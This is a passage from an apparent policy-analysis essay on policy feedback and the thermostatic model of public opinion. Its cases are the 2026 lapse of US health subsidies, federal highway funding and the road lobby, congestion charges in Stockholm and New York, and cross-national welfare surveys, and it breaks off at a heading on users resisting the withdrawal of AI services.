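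Of these explanations, procedure and party fit the votes best. Few Republicans changed sides, perhaps because recipients were scattered and the program was young, but a majority of each chamber still voted for the extension. Those majorities were not enough because the aid was set to expire unless a new law extended it. Republicans had to pass a bill to cut Medicaid, so party discipline mattered more there, and delaying the cuts made the bill less politically risky to vote for.

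### Health care in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. KFF's *Midterm Voters Give Democrats a Big Advantage to Handle Health Care* reports that voters preferred them to Republicans on health care by 49 percent to 30 percent. In 2024, Kamala Harris had led Trump on the issue by only 7 points. Fifty-four percent of midterm voters said the administration's policies had raised their own health costs, and 82 percent of them voted Democratic for the House.

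Blaming Trump for higher premiums may have led people to vote for Democrats, but voters who already disliked him were also more likely to blame him. KFF acknowledges this, but notes that 69 percent of independents who blamed his policies voted for Democrats. This only partly addresses the problem, because some independents may also have already disliked Trump.

A shift among voters worried about health costs is more suggestive. In 2024 Trump won the most worried by 54 percent to 44 percent. KFF's *New Midterm Polling Analyses Capture the Role of Health Costs and Abortion* (2026) reports that in 2026 about two-thirds of voters in key battleground states who were "very concerned" about these costs chose the Democratic Senate candidate. But people who worry about costs may simply vote against whichever party is in power. The same analysis found them about as worried about gas and groceries as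 about health care.

Other polls suggest that the result was mainly due to the economy and Trump himself. In a survey of roughly 100,000 voters described in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News exit polls (2026) found majorities against Trump's tariffs, immigration enforcement and decision to attack Iran. Insurance premiums are part of the cost of living, so health care may have influenced some votes, but these findings do not show how many votes Republicans lost because of the cuts. A better test would be whether Republicans lost more ground where premiums rose most, after allowing for how those places usually vote.

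About six in ten midterm voters wanted the federal government to do more to provide health care. The thermostatic model also predicts that this share will rise after a cut, even if years of subsidized insurance never changed anyone's view of how much help the government should give.

### Prospects for restoring the aid

Voters can punish the party that cut a program without getting the program back. Restoring the subsidies would be evidence that they had become entrenched, especially if Republicans who had let them lapse voted to renew them. By late November 2026, Congress had restored neither form of aid. House Democrats planned to hold votes on the subsidies and Medicaid soon after the new Congress convened on January 3, 2027.

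The Democrats expected to hold more than 250 House seats, enough to pass both bills there. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where they had won at least 54 seats by the day after the election. Reconciliation could avoid that requirement but not a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. On election night Trump posted a picture of a hat bearing the word "Veto." The next morning he said he did not want to spend two years vetoing everything, according to CBS News' *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy*.

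The subsidies look easier to restore than the Medicaid funding because some Republicans have already voted for them. The Medicaid savings helped pay for Trump's tax cuts. Larry Levitt of KFF told CBS News that Democrats could not achieve their full health agenda while Trump was president. National Journal's *Committee leaders seek new pay-fors for potential health care package* (2026) reported that committee leaders were looking for ways to fund a possible health package in late November, but any bill before January would have to pass the outgoing Republican Congress.

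In most states, enrollment for 2027 closes on January 15, twelve days after the new Congress convenes. KFF expects the price of standard marketplace plans to rise by an average of 13 percent that year. The original subsidies will cover much of the increase for people who still qualify, but people above the income limit will pay all of it.

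## Highways, car dependence and the road lobby

The enhanced insurance subsidies ended because Congress did not renew them. Federal highway programs also depend on laws that expire every few years, but Congress has kept renewing them for decades, often through a series of short extensions. Hardly anyone receives a check from these programs, but their defenders include the companies, public agencies and households that have arranged their business or lives around roads.

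### The 1956 law

In 1944 Congress approved a 40,000-mile interstate network but set aside no money for it. Weingroff's *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956*, a history published by the federal highway agency, reports that when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, only 24 percent of the network's roadway was adequate for the traffic it already carried.

Two plans to pay for the interstate network failed in 1955. Eisenhower's advisers wanted to borrow $25 billion and repay it from fuel taxes over 30 years, which would have cost about $12 billion in interest. The House rejected that plan. It also voted 292 to 123 against a bill to raise taxes on road users, after trucking, oil and tire companies campaigned against it. These industries later made up much of the road lobby, but they opposed the bill because they would have had to pay the higher taxes.

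The truckers then explained that they could accept an extra cent or two of fuel tax, though not what they considered an unfair share of the cost. The highway agency gave every member of Congress a book of maps showing where interstates would run in 100 urban areas. In April 1956 the House passed a new bill by 388 votes to 19, and Eisenhower signed the final version in June. It provided for:

- a network of 41,000 miles, to be finished in 13 years;
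- $25 billion in federal money, to cover 90 percent of the cost;
- an increase in the federal gasoline tax from 2 to 3 cents a gallon, along with other taxes on road users;
- a Highway Trust Fund, an account that reserved this revenue for highways.

The transportation analyst Jeff Davis told a House committee that members who had voted down the 1955 bill wanted a guarantee that the new taxes would go only to highways, and that Congress created the fund to provide it. The guarantee also suited the industries that paid the taxes, since they would get better roads in return. Policy feedback cannot explain why these industries changed their minds in 1956, because the program did not exist yet, but it may explain why they defended the fund afterward.

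The 90 percent federal share gave state officials a strong reason to build interstates, because a state could build $100 million worth with $10 million of its own money. Federal transit grants, which began in the 1960s, covered two-thirds of a project's cost, so the same $10 million bought only $30 million worth of buses or rail. An official who thought the two equally useful would choose the highway.

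### How roads led to more roads

Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues, in *The political economy of car dependence* (2020), define a car-dependent transport system as one in which people must drive a lot to meet ordinary needs and cars have largely displaced lower-carbon alternatives. They also describe how such a system grows. A new road makes driving easier, so people drive more, an effect transport researchers call induced demand. Developers build houses where only drivers can conveniently live. Transit loses riders and struggles to serve people who live far apart, so more of them buy cars. In the United States, the additional driving also brought in more fuel tax, which the 1956 law reserved for highways.

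Different organizations had a stake in each step:

| Step | Who gained |
|---|---|
| New roads | Construction, concrete and steel companies; state highway departments |
| More driving | Car, oil, tire and insurance companies; motoring clubs |
| Dispersed housing | Suburban developers and homeowners |
| Weaker transit | Car makers, as former riders bought cars |
| More fuel-tax revenue | State highway departments and their contractors |

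The evidence that freeways dispersed housing is fairly good. Brinkman and Lin (2024), in *Freeway Revolts! The Quality of Life Effects of Highways*, found that freeways slowed growth in central neighborhoods compared with outlying ones. Freeways made central neighborhoods worse to live in and did little for their residents, who already lived close to jobs and shops. People farther out gained more from faster trips. In their model of Chicago, the lower quality of life near freeways accounts for a third of freeways' effect on the central city's decline.

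Fuel taxes gave road builders a dependable income. By the early 1970s, the trust fund automatically received about $6 billion a year, according to Time's *Environment*, including about $4 billion from a gasoline tax that had risen to 4 cents a gallon. But the gasoline tax from traffic on an urban freeway covered only a small fraction of the road's cost. The urban freeways that states later canceled were valued at roughly $29 million a mile. If 100,000 vehicles a day use a mile of freeway and average 15 miles per gallon, they burn about 2.4 million gallons on it in a year. At 4 cents a gallon, that yields $97,000, so the tax would take almost 300 years to cover the cost, or 30 years if the freeway cost a tenth as much.

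Most of the money for urban freeways came from people driving on other roads. More driving led to more freeways because Congress had reserved the fuel tax for highways, a rule it could change.

### Lock-in, lobbying and a liking for cars

People may keep driving because their surroundings leave them little choice, because industries persuade governments to favor cars, or because they like cars. Suppose a nurse lives 12 miles from her hospital and no bus connects the two. She would still have to drive if highway lobbying ended tomorrow, but lobbying may explain why her county widens the road instead of running a bus. A colleague who lives beside a subway station but drives to work, even though the train is as fast and costs less, presumably prefers driving.

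The nurse's situation is physical lock-in, but policy affects how severe it is. Mattioli and colleagues point out that cities with similar population densities differ a good deal in transit quality. Scattered suburbs can have useful service if one agency coordinates the timetables, sells a single ticket and uses profitable routes to subsidize the rest. British governments did the opposite in the 1980s by deregulating local buses outside London. Fares rose, ridership fell, and the private operators have since fought attempts to regulate them again.

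According to the review, the road lobby mainly aims to protect road spending from competing priorities and changes of government. Once a government has earmarked money for roads, lobbyists have less to do. Governments may also help car makers without being asked, because many jobs and much tax revenue depend on the industry. The lobby's influence is therefore hard to measure, since a lack of visible lobbying could mean either that the industry is weak or that it already has what it wants.

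American transit figures suggest that many people wanted cars before the interstates existed. Riders took 23.4 billion trips in 1945, 11.6 billion in 1955 and 7.3 billion in 1970, according to the Federal Highway Administration (2013). Almost three-quarters of the decline came before the 1956 interstate law. Wartime rationing of gasoline and tires had made the 1945 figure unusually high, but people evidently switched to cars in large numbers as soon as they could.

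These preferences had developed under policies that favored cars. The historian Peter Norton, whose work the review discusses, describes how early collisions in American cities led to demands for tighter control of motorists. Motorists and car companies redefined the problem, and cities moved pedestrians out of the way instead. From the 1930s, federal housing finance favored suburban single-family homes. By 1950, people were choosing cars in cities that governments had already begun to rebuild for drivers.

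Car use may also affect how people vote. Car-dependent suburbs of London, Toronto and San Francisco have supported lower transit subsidies. The geographer Alan Walks argues that suburban life makes people more sympathetic to private solutions, though he accepts that some moved there because they already held such views. This is the same selection problem that studies of Medicaid and voting faced, but without a lottery to help solve it.

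Mattioli and colleagues conclude that the parts of the car-dependent transport system reinforce one another, which makes the system very hard to disrupt. However, their summary lists only the connections that reinforce car use and does not estimate their strength. Much of their evidence on suburbs comes from English-speaking countries, where sprawl is most extreme. Attempts to change the system make it easier to judge whether it is locked in.

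### The freeway revolts

Soon after interstate construction began, residents of many cities fought the loss of homes, shops and parks. Planners had often routed the highways through poor Black neighborhoods, and civil rights activists joined the protests. By the end of the 1960s, opponents could also use new laws that protected parks and required agencies to consider environmental damage.

Federal funding rules kept some projects alive after local support collapsed. A governor who canceled an interstate lost the federal money for it and could not spend that money on transit. Francis Sargent, who became governor of Massachusetts in 1969, faced this choice in Boston. As the state's public works commissioner he had supported an ambitious road program, but in 1970 he suspended two planned expressways. In 1972 he canceled them, saying the region was in a "vicious cycle" of cars, highways and traffic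 jams. He also lobbied Congress to let states keep the money.

Congress did so in 1973. Over the next 16 years, states gave up 343 miles of planned interstates, worth $9.8 billion, and used the money for other projects. That was less than 1 percent of the network's mileage, but the protests also led planners to move or redesign other routes. Brinkman and Lin's *Freeway Revolts!*, an earlier version of the Chicago study, found that construction departed from the original plans as the revolts spread, especially in central neighborhoods.

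This was self-undermining feedback, because the first urban freeways showed residents elsewhere what to expect. It is a weaker test of physical lock-in, since no commuters or suburbs depend on an unbuilt freeway. The protesters prevented new dependence on cars in a few places but did not have to persuade anyone to give up a road they already used.

### Highway money for transit

In 1956 the transit industry's association asked Congress only to exempt buses from the fuel tax. Most transit companies were still private. Over the next decade, cities took over many failing companies and found that fares did not cover operating costs. By the mid-1960s, members of Congress from New York City wanted a share of the trust fund, which newspapers had begun to call "sacrosanct."

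The Senate voted in 1972 to let cities spend some Highway Trust Fund money on rail transit, but the House refused. A compromise bill that left the fund untouched died on the last day of the session because too few House members had stayed in Washington to vote. The two chambers tried again in 1973 and, after arguing for three months, agreed that cities could spend up to $200 million from the fund on buses in fiscal 1975 and use their share of urban road money for rail from 1976. The House approved the bill 382 to 34.

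The highway coalition lost partly because some of its members now had other interests. Representative John Kluczynski of Chicago, a longtime defender of the fund, changed sides under pressure from Mayor Richard Daley, whose transit system was running deficits. New air pollution rules also made the old policy harder to defend. In January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency released a draft plan for Los Angeles that would have cut driving by 82 percent in the smoggiest months. The Arab oil embargo was not a cause, since it began two months after President Richard Nixon signed the law.

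The $200 million for buses was initially only about 3 percent of the fund's annual income. But in 1982 Congress gave transit a permanent share of the fuel tax in a separate Mass Transit Account, and by 2015 about a fifth of the tax went to transit and other non-highway projects, according to Fortune (2015).

Transit now has its own defenders within the highway funding system. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed abolishing the Mass Transit Account. Mondaq's *DOT Secretary Duffy Reiterates Surface Transportation Reauthorization Priorities* reports that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee both opposed this, and that the committee left it out of its bill. That September, the association that had asked only for a tax exemption in 1956 brought its members to Washington to lobby for guaranteed funding (Sowers 2026, *Transit advocates pressing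 Congress*). Opening the fund to transit weakened the highway builders' monopoly on it and gave the fund more supporters.

### Congestion charges in Stockholm and New York

A congestion charge makes drivers pay to use busy streets they have used for free. They notice the charge on the first day, when the promised reduction in traffic is still a forecast, so these plans usually poll badly in advance. Edinburgh held a vote in 2005 without trying the charge first, and about three-quarters of voters rejected it. Stockholm held its vote after a trial of the charge.

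Stockholm's trial ran from January to July 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid each time they crossed a boundary around the inner city. In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street.

| | Stockholm | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for a car | 10 to 20 kronor per crossing, with a daily limit of 60 | $9 a day at peak times |
| Change in traffic entering the zone | About −20% | About −11% in the first year |
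| Opinion before | Just over a third of residents in favor | 29% of state voters in favor, 51% against (December 2024) |
| Opinion after | 53% voted in favor (September 2006); about two-thirds in favor by late 2007 | About 40% of state voters against (spring 2025) |

The Stockholm traffic results are especially convincing because the government removed the charge and later brought it back. Most of the traffic returned when the trial ended, then fell again by a similar amount when the charge became permanent in August 2007.

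Support for Stockholm's congestion charge grew once people could see emptier streets, and many drivers found that it cost them less than they had feared, so the feedback was self-reinforcing. Some residents may also have accepted the charge simply because it was in place. This growth in support is consistent with the thermostatic model, because people could want to keep the charge without wanting to pay more.

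The charge also benefited its opponents. A center-right coalition that had criticized it won the national election on the day of the referendum, then kept the charge and assigned the revenue to road building. Voters in most of the suburban municipalities that held their own referendums had rejected the charge, and new roads were a way to compensate them.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, suspended a $15 toll weeks before it was due to start in 2024, then revived it at $9 after that year's elections. The toll raised more than $500 million in its first year, according to the transit agency, and is meant to support $15 billion of borrowing for transit projects. As the agency borrows against the toll, repealing it becomes more expensive, because the debt would have to be repaid with other money.

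In February 2025 the Trump administration tried to withdraw federal approval for the toll, but a federal judge blocked the attempt in May. This makes the polling harder to interpret, because opposition fell after New Yorkers experienced the toll but also after an unpopular president attacked it. The threat of repeal may have increased support for the toll, as it did for the Affordable Care Act. Stockholm provides better evidence that using a policy can make people like it, because support there kept growing after the dispute had died down.

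### The fuel tax since 1993

Americans have defended highway spending more successfully than the tax that pays for it. Congress last raised the federal gasoline tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, called the increase the "largest tax increase in the history of the world," and in 2000 Republicans sponsored a bill to repeal it. Some opponents objected mainly to how the money was used, because part of it then went toward reducing the deficit.

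The tax is fixed at 18.4 cents, so inflation reduces its value every year without a vote. Fortune reports that the trust fund lost about a third of its buying power between 1993 and 2008, and prices have risen a good deal since. Hacker found the same drift in social benefits, but here it reduced the real charge to drivers.

Members of Congress often blame the decline in Highway Trust Fund revenue on electric cars, whose owners pay no fuel tax. Nelson and Rowangould (2026), in *Evaluating Federal Electric Vehicle Fee Equity and Highway Trust Fund Revenue*, used mileage records for every vehicle in Vermont and found that inflation was a much more important cause. They also found that 80 percent of gasoline and diesel vehicle owners pay less in federal fuel tax than the $130 annual fee Congress has proposed for electric car owners. The owner of a car that gets 25 miles to the gallon would have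 to drive almost 17,700 miles a year to pay that much.

Under the 1956 law, a shortage in the fund was supposed to reduce payments to states. Highway supporters were already testing that limit in 1978, when a House committee promoted a large spending increase that would have put the fund on course for bankruptcy, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Mending or Ending the Highway Trust Fund*. In this century, Congress has let spending exceed the fund's revenue and covered the difference from general taxes. These transfers have totaled more than $275 billion since the mid-2000s, according to Fast Company's *America has a looming highway budget crisis*.

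Congress has kept funding highways even though it no longer holds to the principle that their users should pay for them. This is good evidence that the program is entrenched, but not that the public supports every part of it. Drivers can want better roads and still resent higher fuel taxes, and Congress can satisfy both wishes by transferring money from general taxes.

### The fund and the law in late 2026

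The Congressional Budget Office projected in June 2026 that, without new legislation, the fund's highway account would be $86 billion short by the end of 2031 and its transit account $45.2 billion short. Roll Call's *CBO* (2026) reports that a House bill to renew federal transportation programs would increase these shortfalls to $99.5 billion and $48.2 billion. The bill would authorize $580 billion over five years and leave gasoline and diesel taxes unchanged. It would add annual fees of $130 for electric cars and $35 for hybrids, rising slightly from 2029. In 2031 the fees would bring in $1.2 billion, while the shortfall would grow by $40 billion.

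The House transportation committee approved the bill in May by 62 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The tax committee had not decided how to pay for it, and the Senate had made little progress on its own version.

The previous law, passed in 2021, was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it to December 11. At the end of November, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicted another extension, perhaps of six months or a year. The truckers' association that publishes Land Line hopes its favored provisions, including money for truck parking, will survive into the next bill.

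Highway programs must pass through the same stages in Congress as the insurance subsidies did, but their beneficiaries include every state government and companies with allies in both parties. An expiry date is less dangerous when neither party wants the program to lapse, but it still makes Congress regularly reconsider who should pay. Another extension would leave that question to the Congress that convenes in January 2027, about a year before the fund is expected to run out of money in 2028.

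## Do established programs weaken the thermostat?

Congress has kept paying for highways largely because organized groups want it to. The thermostatic model describes how the wider public reacts to spending, and a program can last for decades without changing that reaction. People may go on asking for less whenever the budget grows. An established program would weaken this response if people came to want the level of spending they had grown used to.

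### A formula for adaptation

The usual thermostatic model takes the preferred level, P*, as given. Suppose instead that it depends partly on policy:

P* = a + λP

Here *a* stands for everything else that affects how much people want, and λ (lambda) is the share of a change in policy that carries over into preferences. Since relative preference, R, is P* − P,

R = a − (1 − λ)P

This is an illustration and not an established model. If policy and the preferred level both start at 100 and the government raises policy to 120, the result depends on λ:

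| λ | New P* | New R | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 90 | −30 | Less than they wanted before (self-undermining) |
| 0 | 100 | −20 | A return to 100 |
| 0.5 | 110 | −10 | A cut half as large |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | The new level (self-reinforcing) |
| 1.2 | 124 | +4 | Further growth (accelerating) |

When λ is 0.5, people object only half as much to the expansion, but the expansion may still not last. If the government cuts policy to 110 to satisfy them, the preferred level falls to 105, and R is −5. Another cut of 5 brings R to −2.5, and the cuts continue until policy is back at 100. Partial adaptation slows the return to the old level but doesn't prevent it, as long as people adapt to cuts as readily as to increases. A lasting effect on policy requires either a λ of at least 1 or preferences that rise more easily than they fall.

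### Adaptation or inattention

A weak response may also mean that people have not noticed the change. If the preferred level stays at 100 but people notice only half of the increase, they think policy is at 110, and a survey will put R at −10. That is the same result as when they notice everything and λ is 0.5. If θ is the share of the increase that people notice, and they adapt only to what they notice, then

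measured R = −20 × θ × (1 − λ)

A reading of −10 could mean full attention and half adaptation, half attention and no adaptation, or many combinations in between, such as θ = 0.625 and λ = 0.2. The difference matters politically because people who have not noticed an increase may turn against it when an opposition party tells them about it, while people who have come to want it will not.

Opinion in Wlezien's American data responded less to social spending than to defense spending. Better educated people reacted more to social spending than others did, which suggests that part of the public had not heard about it. But better educated people also depend less on social programs and may have adapted to them less, so recipients' attachment to the programs could also explain the weaker response.

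*Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2010) compares the United States, Britain and Canada, and links the strength of the thermostatic response to political institutions and to how much voters care about a policy area. In a federal system, for example, several governments may fund the same service, so voters have more trouble telling whether total spending has gone up. These differences also suggest that attention affects the response, but they do not rule out adaptation. Pensions and health care are both long established and important to voters, so attention would strengthen the response to them, adaptation would weaken it, and the two effects could cancel out.

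People may also react to government as a whole rather than to separate programs. Suppose a government raises pension spending and cuts defense spending by the same amount. Voters who judge only the total will see no change, so a researcher who looks only at pensions will find no thermostatic response. Yet the same voters would have objected if the whole budget had grown.

### Raising a policy and then reversing it

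Reversals distinguish these explanations better. Suppose R starts at 0, and the government raises policy from 100 to 120, leaves it there for some years and then returns it to 100.

| How people respond | R at 120 | R after the return to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| They never adapt | −20 | 0 |
| They adapt halfway, then adapt back | −10 | 0 |
| They adapt halfway and keep the higher preference | −10 | +10 |
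| They never adapt, and notice half of both changes | −10 | 0 |
| They never adapt, and notice half of the rise but all of the cut | −10 | +10 |

If R is +10 after policy has returned to 100, people want some of the increase restored, even though policy is back where it was when they were satisfied. Simple inattention and reversible adaptation can't produce this result, but uneven attention can, and it is a realistic possibility because people usually notice losses more than gains. Researchers would therefore need to ask how much people think the government is spending. People who noticed only half of the rise but all of the cut would believe that policy had fallen to 90, below where it started. People who had adapted to the higher level could correctly put policy at 100 and want 110.

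A comparison group would also be useful. If a recession makes everyone want more help while one region's program is cut, R will rise there whether or not anyone has adapted. A similar region whose policy stayed at 100 would show how much of the rise was due to the recession.

The enhanced health insurance subsidies roughly followed this pattern, since Congress raised them in 2021 and let them return to the original formula in 2026. If people had come to expect the larger subsidies, they should want more government help now than they did before 2021. About six in ten midterm voters want the government to do more, but showing an increase would require comparing their answers with those similar people gave to the same question before 2021. Insurance has also become more expensive since then, so people could want more help even if the larger subsidies had never existed. The health law stayed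 popular after the threat of repeal receded, which is related evidence, but Congress never repealed the law, so people were reacting to a possible cut rather than an actual one.

### Spending and opinion in 21 countries

Most of the available evidence compares countries. In *Beyond Positive and Negative*, Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi used an international survey carried out in 1996 and 2006 in 21 developed democracies, 13 of them in both years. Respondents said whether their government should spend more, less or the same on education, health care, pensions and unemployment benefits. The question included a warning that "much more" might require a tax increase. The answers, scored from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), measure relative preference.

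Because each round of the survey had different respondents, the researchers sorted them into 27 groups by age, education and social class. This let them compare, for example, young working-class people with little schooling across countries and years. They related each group's average answer to its country's spending, as a share of the economy, over the previous one to five years. They also adjusted for income, party preference, economic growth, unemployment and inequality.

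The table gives their estimates for average spending over the previous five years, with standard errors in parentheses. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| Support for more spending on | Effect of spending on that program | Effect of total social spending |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.027 (0.047) | +0.124 (0.058)* |
| Health care | −0.058 (0.036) | −0.026 (0.042) |
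| Pensions | +0.012 (0.043) | −0.116 (0.040)* |
| Unemployment benefits | −0.083 (0.042)* | −0.046 (0.048) |

A negative figure means that people in countries that spent more were less eager for a further increase. The result for unemployment benefits is the most consistent, holding for most time lags and sets of control variables. The result for health care depends heavily on the controls. The estimate is −0.114 when economic growth is the only national condition in the controls, but shrinks to −0.032 when the analysis also adjusts for unemployment.

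Busemeyer and colleagues call the negative results "self-undermining," but they accept that people can want no further increase in a generous program without having turned against it. If people have a rough idea of what their government spends, a negative figure implies only that λ in the adaptation formula is below 1. It cannot show how far below, because the survey does not measure opinion in the same units as spending. Danes might want unemployment benefits twice as generous as those Americans want and still be less keen on an increase, because they already have more.

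The near-zero result for pensions would be expected if λ were 1 and people had fully adapted to their own country's system. The researchers mention strong support for the status quo as a possible explanation. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that pensions differ from unemployment benefits. The gap between the two estimates is 0.095, only about 1.6 times its standard error if the estimates are independent. Pension opinion also responded negatively to total social spending, so people may have been reacting to the size of the welfare state as a whole.

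Education is the only area with signs of accelerating feedback, and the evidence is weak. Support for more education spending was higher where total social spending was higher, but not where education spending was higher. People in large welfare states may therefore want more education spending for reasons unrelated to how much their governments already spend on it. The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped groups with fewer than twenty people.

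Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that accelerating feedback may be more common in younger parts of the welfare state, while the public is more likely to be satisfied with mature programs or to resist their growth. If so, demand would stop growing as a program aged, and its thermostat would become stronger. Four policy areas are too few to establish this, and education is an odd example of a young policy area, since most of these countries had public schools long before they had unemployment insurance. The researchers have in mind newer parts of education, such as early childhood education and lifelong learning, but the survey asked about education in general.

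In 2006, 60 percent of Danes wanted unemployment spending to stay the same, while in one of the other countries only 6 percent wanted health spending to stay the same. The Danish figure could mean that Danes had grown attached to their system or that it matched what they had wanted all along, since R is zero either way. Some respondents probably also chose the middle answer because they were unsure.

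The study's main weakness is that it mostly compares countries rather than following the same country through a change in policy. Danes differ from Americans in many lasting ways, any of which could affect opinion. The researchers recommend surveys that interview the same people repeatedly as spending changes.

Researchers could also tell people the current pension and ask what it should be, which would measure the preferred level directly. But people tend to give answers close to any figure they have just seen, and this would look like adaptation. Showing different figures to randomly chosen respondents would reveal how much the figure shifts their answers.

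### Published estimates of policy feedback

Counting published results does not settle the question either. Most of the 578 estimates of policy feedback in the studies Larsen reviewed were not statistically significant. The median test statistic was 1.62, below the usual threshold of 1.96. For the 94 estimates where he could calculate a comparable effect size, a difference of one standard deviation in policy went with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations in opinion or participation. He covered only published work, which tends to overstate effects because journals are more likely to accept significant results.

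Among the estimates with a clear direction, social policies raised support for social policy more often than they reduced it. This does not show that self-reinforcing feedback is stronger than the thermostat, because Larsen left out studies that used averages or totals of public opinion, including some of Soroka and Wlezien's, and much of the evidence for the thermostat comes from such studies. Most of the studies he included observed people only once, so they cannot distinguish an immediate reaction from a slow change in preferences.

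### When opinion also shapes policy

Comparing countries is also difficult because governments respond to voters. Suppose people in one country want a policy level of 100, people in another want 50, and each government provides 90 percent of what its voters want. The first country has a policy level of 90 and an R of +10, and the second has a policy level of 45 and an R of +5, so the public that already gets more of the policy also wants a larger increase. A researcher could easily mistake this for accelerating feedback, even though policy has no effect on preferences in this example.

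Breznau (2014), in *Simultaneous Feedback between Public Opinion and Social Policy*, objected that earlier tests had examined the effect of opinion on policy or of policy on opinion, but not both together. He built a model in which each could affect the other and applied it to data from the same international survey program that Busemeyer and colleagues used, along with data on social spending and an index of how well benefits let people live without a wage.

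In the later journal article, Breznau (2017), in *Positive returns and equilibrium*, argues that opinion and policy can form a stable system despite cycles and sudden changes. The adaptation formula shows what stability would require. If a government keeps adjusting policy until R is zero, policy settles at

P = a ÷ (1 − λ)

With *a* at 50 and λ at 0.5, policy settles at 100. If an aging population raises *a* by 10, policy rises by 20, to 120. Without adaptation, it would have risen by only 10. Adaptation therefore makes policy more sensitive to other causes of demand. If λ is above 1, each increase creates demand for another, and only a limit such as the available tax revenue can stop the growth. If Breznau is right about stability, λ is probably below 1 in the long run, at least in this simple version.

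Breznau also concludes that feedback can favor cuts as well as growth. Pierson's theory of increasing returns explained why welfare states kept expanding, but Breznau thinks that the same process can lead people to expect less from government after retrenchment. In that case, support for a program would fall after it was cut, and people would not keep demanding that it be restored. Loss aversion suggests instead that people keep wanting what they have lost.

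Earlier cases give Breznau's theory little support. Public attitudes toward the poor hardly changed after Congress ended the old cash welfare program in 1996, but people valued the Affordable Care Act more when Republicans threatened it. Perhaps the public reacted differently because few voters had ever expected to need welfare, while many could imagine losing their health insurance.

Models in which policy and opinion affect each other are hard to estimate. A researcher usually needs something that changes policy without directly changing opinion to isolate policy's effect on opinion, but most events that change a welfare state also change how people think about it. Breznau calls a general theory of the system a daunting task and treats his model as a test of whether stable two-way causation is plausible.

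### Pensions and four decades of American opinion

A weakened thermostat seems most likely for pensions, because people plan their lives around them. In a study of European attitudes, Fernández and Jaime-Castillo (2013) asked whether pension feedback was positive or negative. Larsen cites them for the view that a policy can lose support through unforeseen consequences. One of the attitudes they studied was support for raising pension contributions, which is hard to interpret. A worker who pays 20 percent of her wages toward a public pension may be equally opposed to paying 22 percent and to receiving a smaller pension. Her opposition to the increase is therefore little evidence of what pension she wants.

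American polling on Social Security covers a much longer period. Mettler and her colleagues found that support for spending on the program has been stable since the 1980s. Usually, about half of Americans or more say the country spends too little on it, and only a small minority say it spends too much. Over the same period, spending on the program more than doubled after inflation. By the basic identity, if P rises and R stays the same, P* must have risen by as much as P. That looks like complete adaptation, with a λ of about 1.

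But whether a steady R is evidence of adaptation depends on how people judge the level of spending. Much of the growth in Social Security spending came from an increase in the number of retirees. The program cost a little over 4 percent of the economy in the mid-1980s and about 5 percent in the mid-2020s, a far smaller change. If people judge the program by its share of the economy, or by what a typical retiree receives relative to her former wages, then policy hardly changed, and the thermostatic model would predict a steady R without any adaptation.

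Other influences could also have raised the preferred level. Many private employers stopped offering traditional pensions during these decades, which gave workers a reason to want a larger public pension. Wlezien's finding that Americans wanted steadily higher social appropriations is ambiguous for the same reason.

The rise in the full retirement age offers a rough test in the other direction. From 2000 it gradually reduced the pension a person could claim at any given age, yet support for spending remained stable. People may have adapted to the less generous rules, but it is more likely that few noticed, because Congress had passed the change in 1983 and phased it in over decades.

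### Fast reactions and slow preferences

Short-term data can show a normal thermostat even while a program is slowly changing what people want. Suppose policy rises from 100 to 120 and stays there, and each year the preferred level moves 5 percent of the remaining distance toward actual policy.

| Years after the increase | P* | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −20 |
| 1 | 101 | −19 |
| 10 | 108 | −12 |
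| 30 | 116 | −4 |

If the government raises spending by another 2 in any of these years, R immediately drops by 2. A researcher who studies annual changes will therefore find a strong thermostatic response and almost no adaptation. Another who compares countries whose programs have been stable for fifty years may find that people everywhere are fairly satisfied with very different levels of spending. That researcher may conclude that there is no thermostat, even though the people in both studies behave in the same way.

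Preferences could change this slowly because people often form their basic views of government when they are young. Busemeyer and colleagues cite research showing that opinion on the welfare state often shifts more because generations replace one another than because individuals change their minds. Someone who was 50 when a pension program began may always regard it as an experiment, while her grandchildren grew up with it. Busemeyer and colleagues also found that spending three or four years earlier predicted opinion more reliably than the most recent spending, though that lag is much shorter than a generation.

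Differences in time scale also explain why countries can remain far apart. If every public wanted the same amount and governments simply followed opinion, low-spending countries would gradually catch up with high-spending ones. The thermostatic model avoids this prediction by assuming that each country has its own preferred level. It does not explain where that level comes from, but policy feedback may. Americans can react to cuts by asking for more public health insurance, as they did after 2016, without coming to want a European system. But the historical evidence is not strong. Busemeyer and colleagues report that the sociologist Mads Jæger found little sign that support for the welfare state is generally highest where benefits are most generous.

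### Why programs last even when the thermostat works

A program can survive without weakening the thermostat. Even if λ is zero, people who object to an increase from 100 to 120 want policy to return to 100, not to disappear, and would object just as strongly to a cut from 100 to 80.

People can also object to how a program works and still support its purpose. In *Policy feedback and pathways*, Daugbjerg and Kay separate feedback on the ideas behind a policy from feedback on the instruments used to carry it out, and argue that negative feedback on the instruments can be part of how a policy endures. For example, the Affordable Care Act's original subsidies outlasted its unpopular penalty for people without insurance. Nordic governments have opened some welfare services to private providers, often in response to public demand, without dismantling the welfare state.

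Finally, a government may be slow to do what the public asks, which gives preferences time to catch up with policy. Suppose again that policy has risen to 120, the public wants 100, and the preferred level rises each year by 5 percent of the gap. If the government also cuts policy each year by 20 percent of the gap, policy and preferences eventually meet at 104. If the program's defenders hold the cuts to 2 percent of the gap, policy and preferences meet at about 114. People adapt at the same rate in both cases, and the thermostatic response is the same. The second program ends up with more public support because its constituency, or a difficult legislative procedure, slowed the cuts.

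## Users who resisted the withdrawal of AI services

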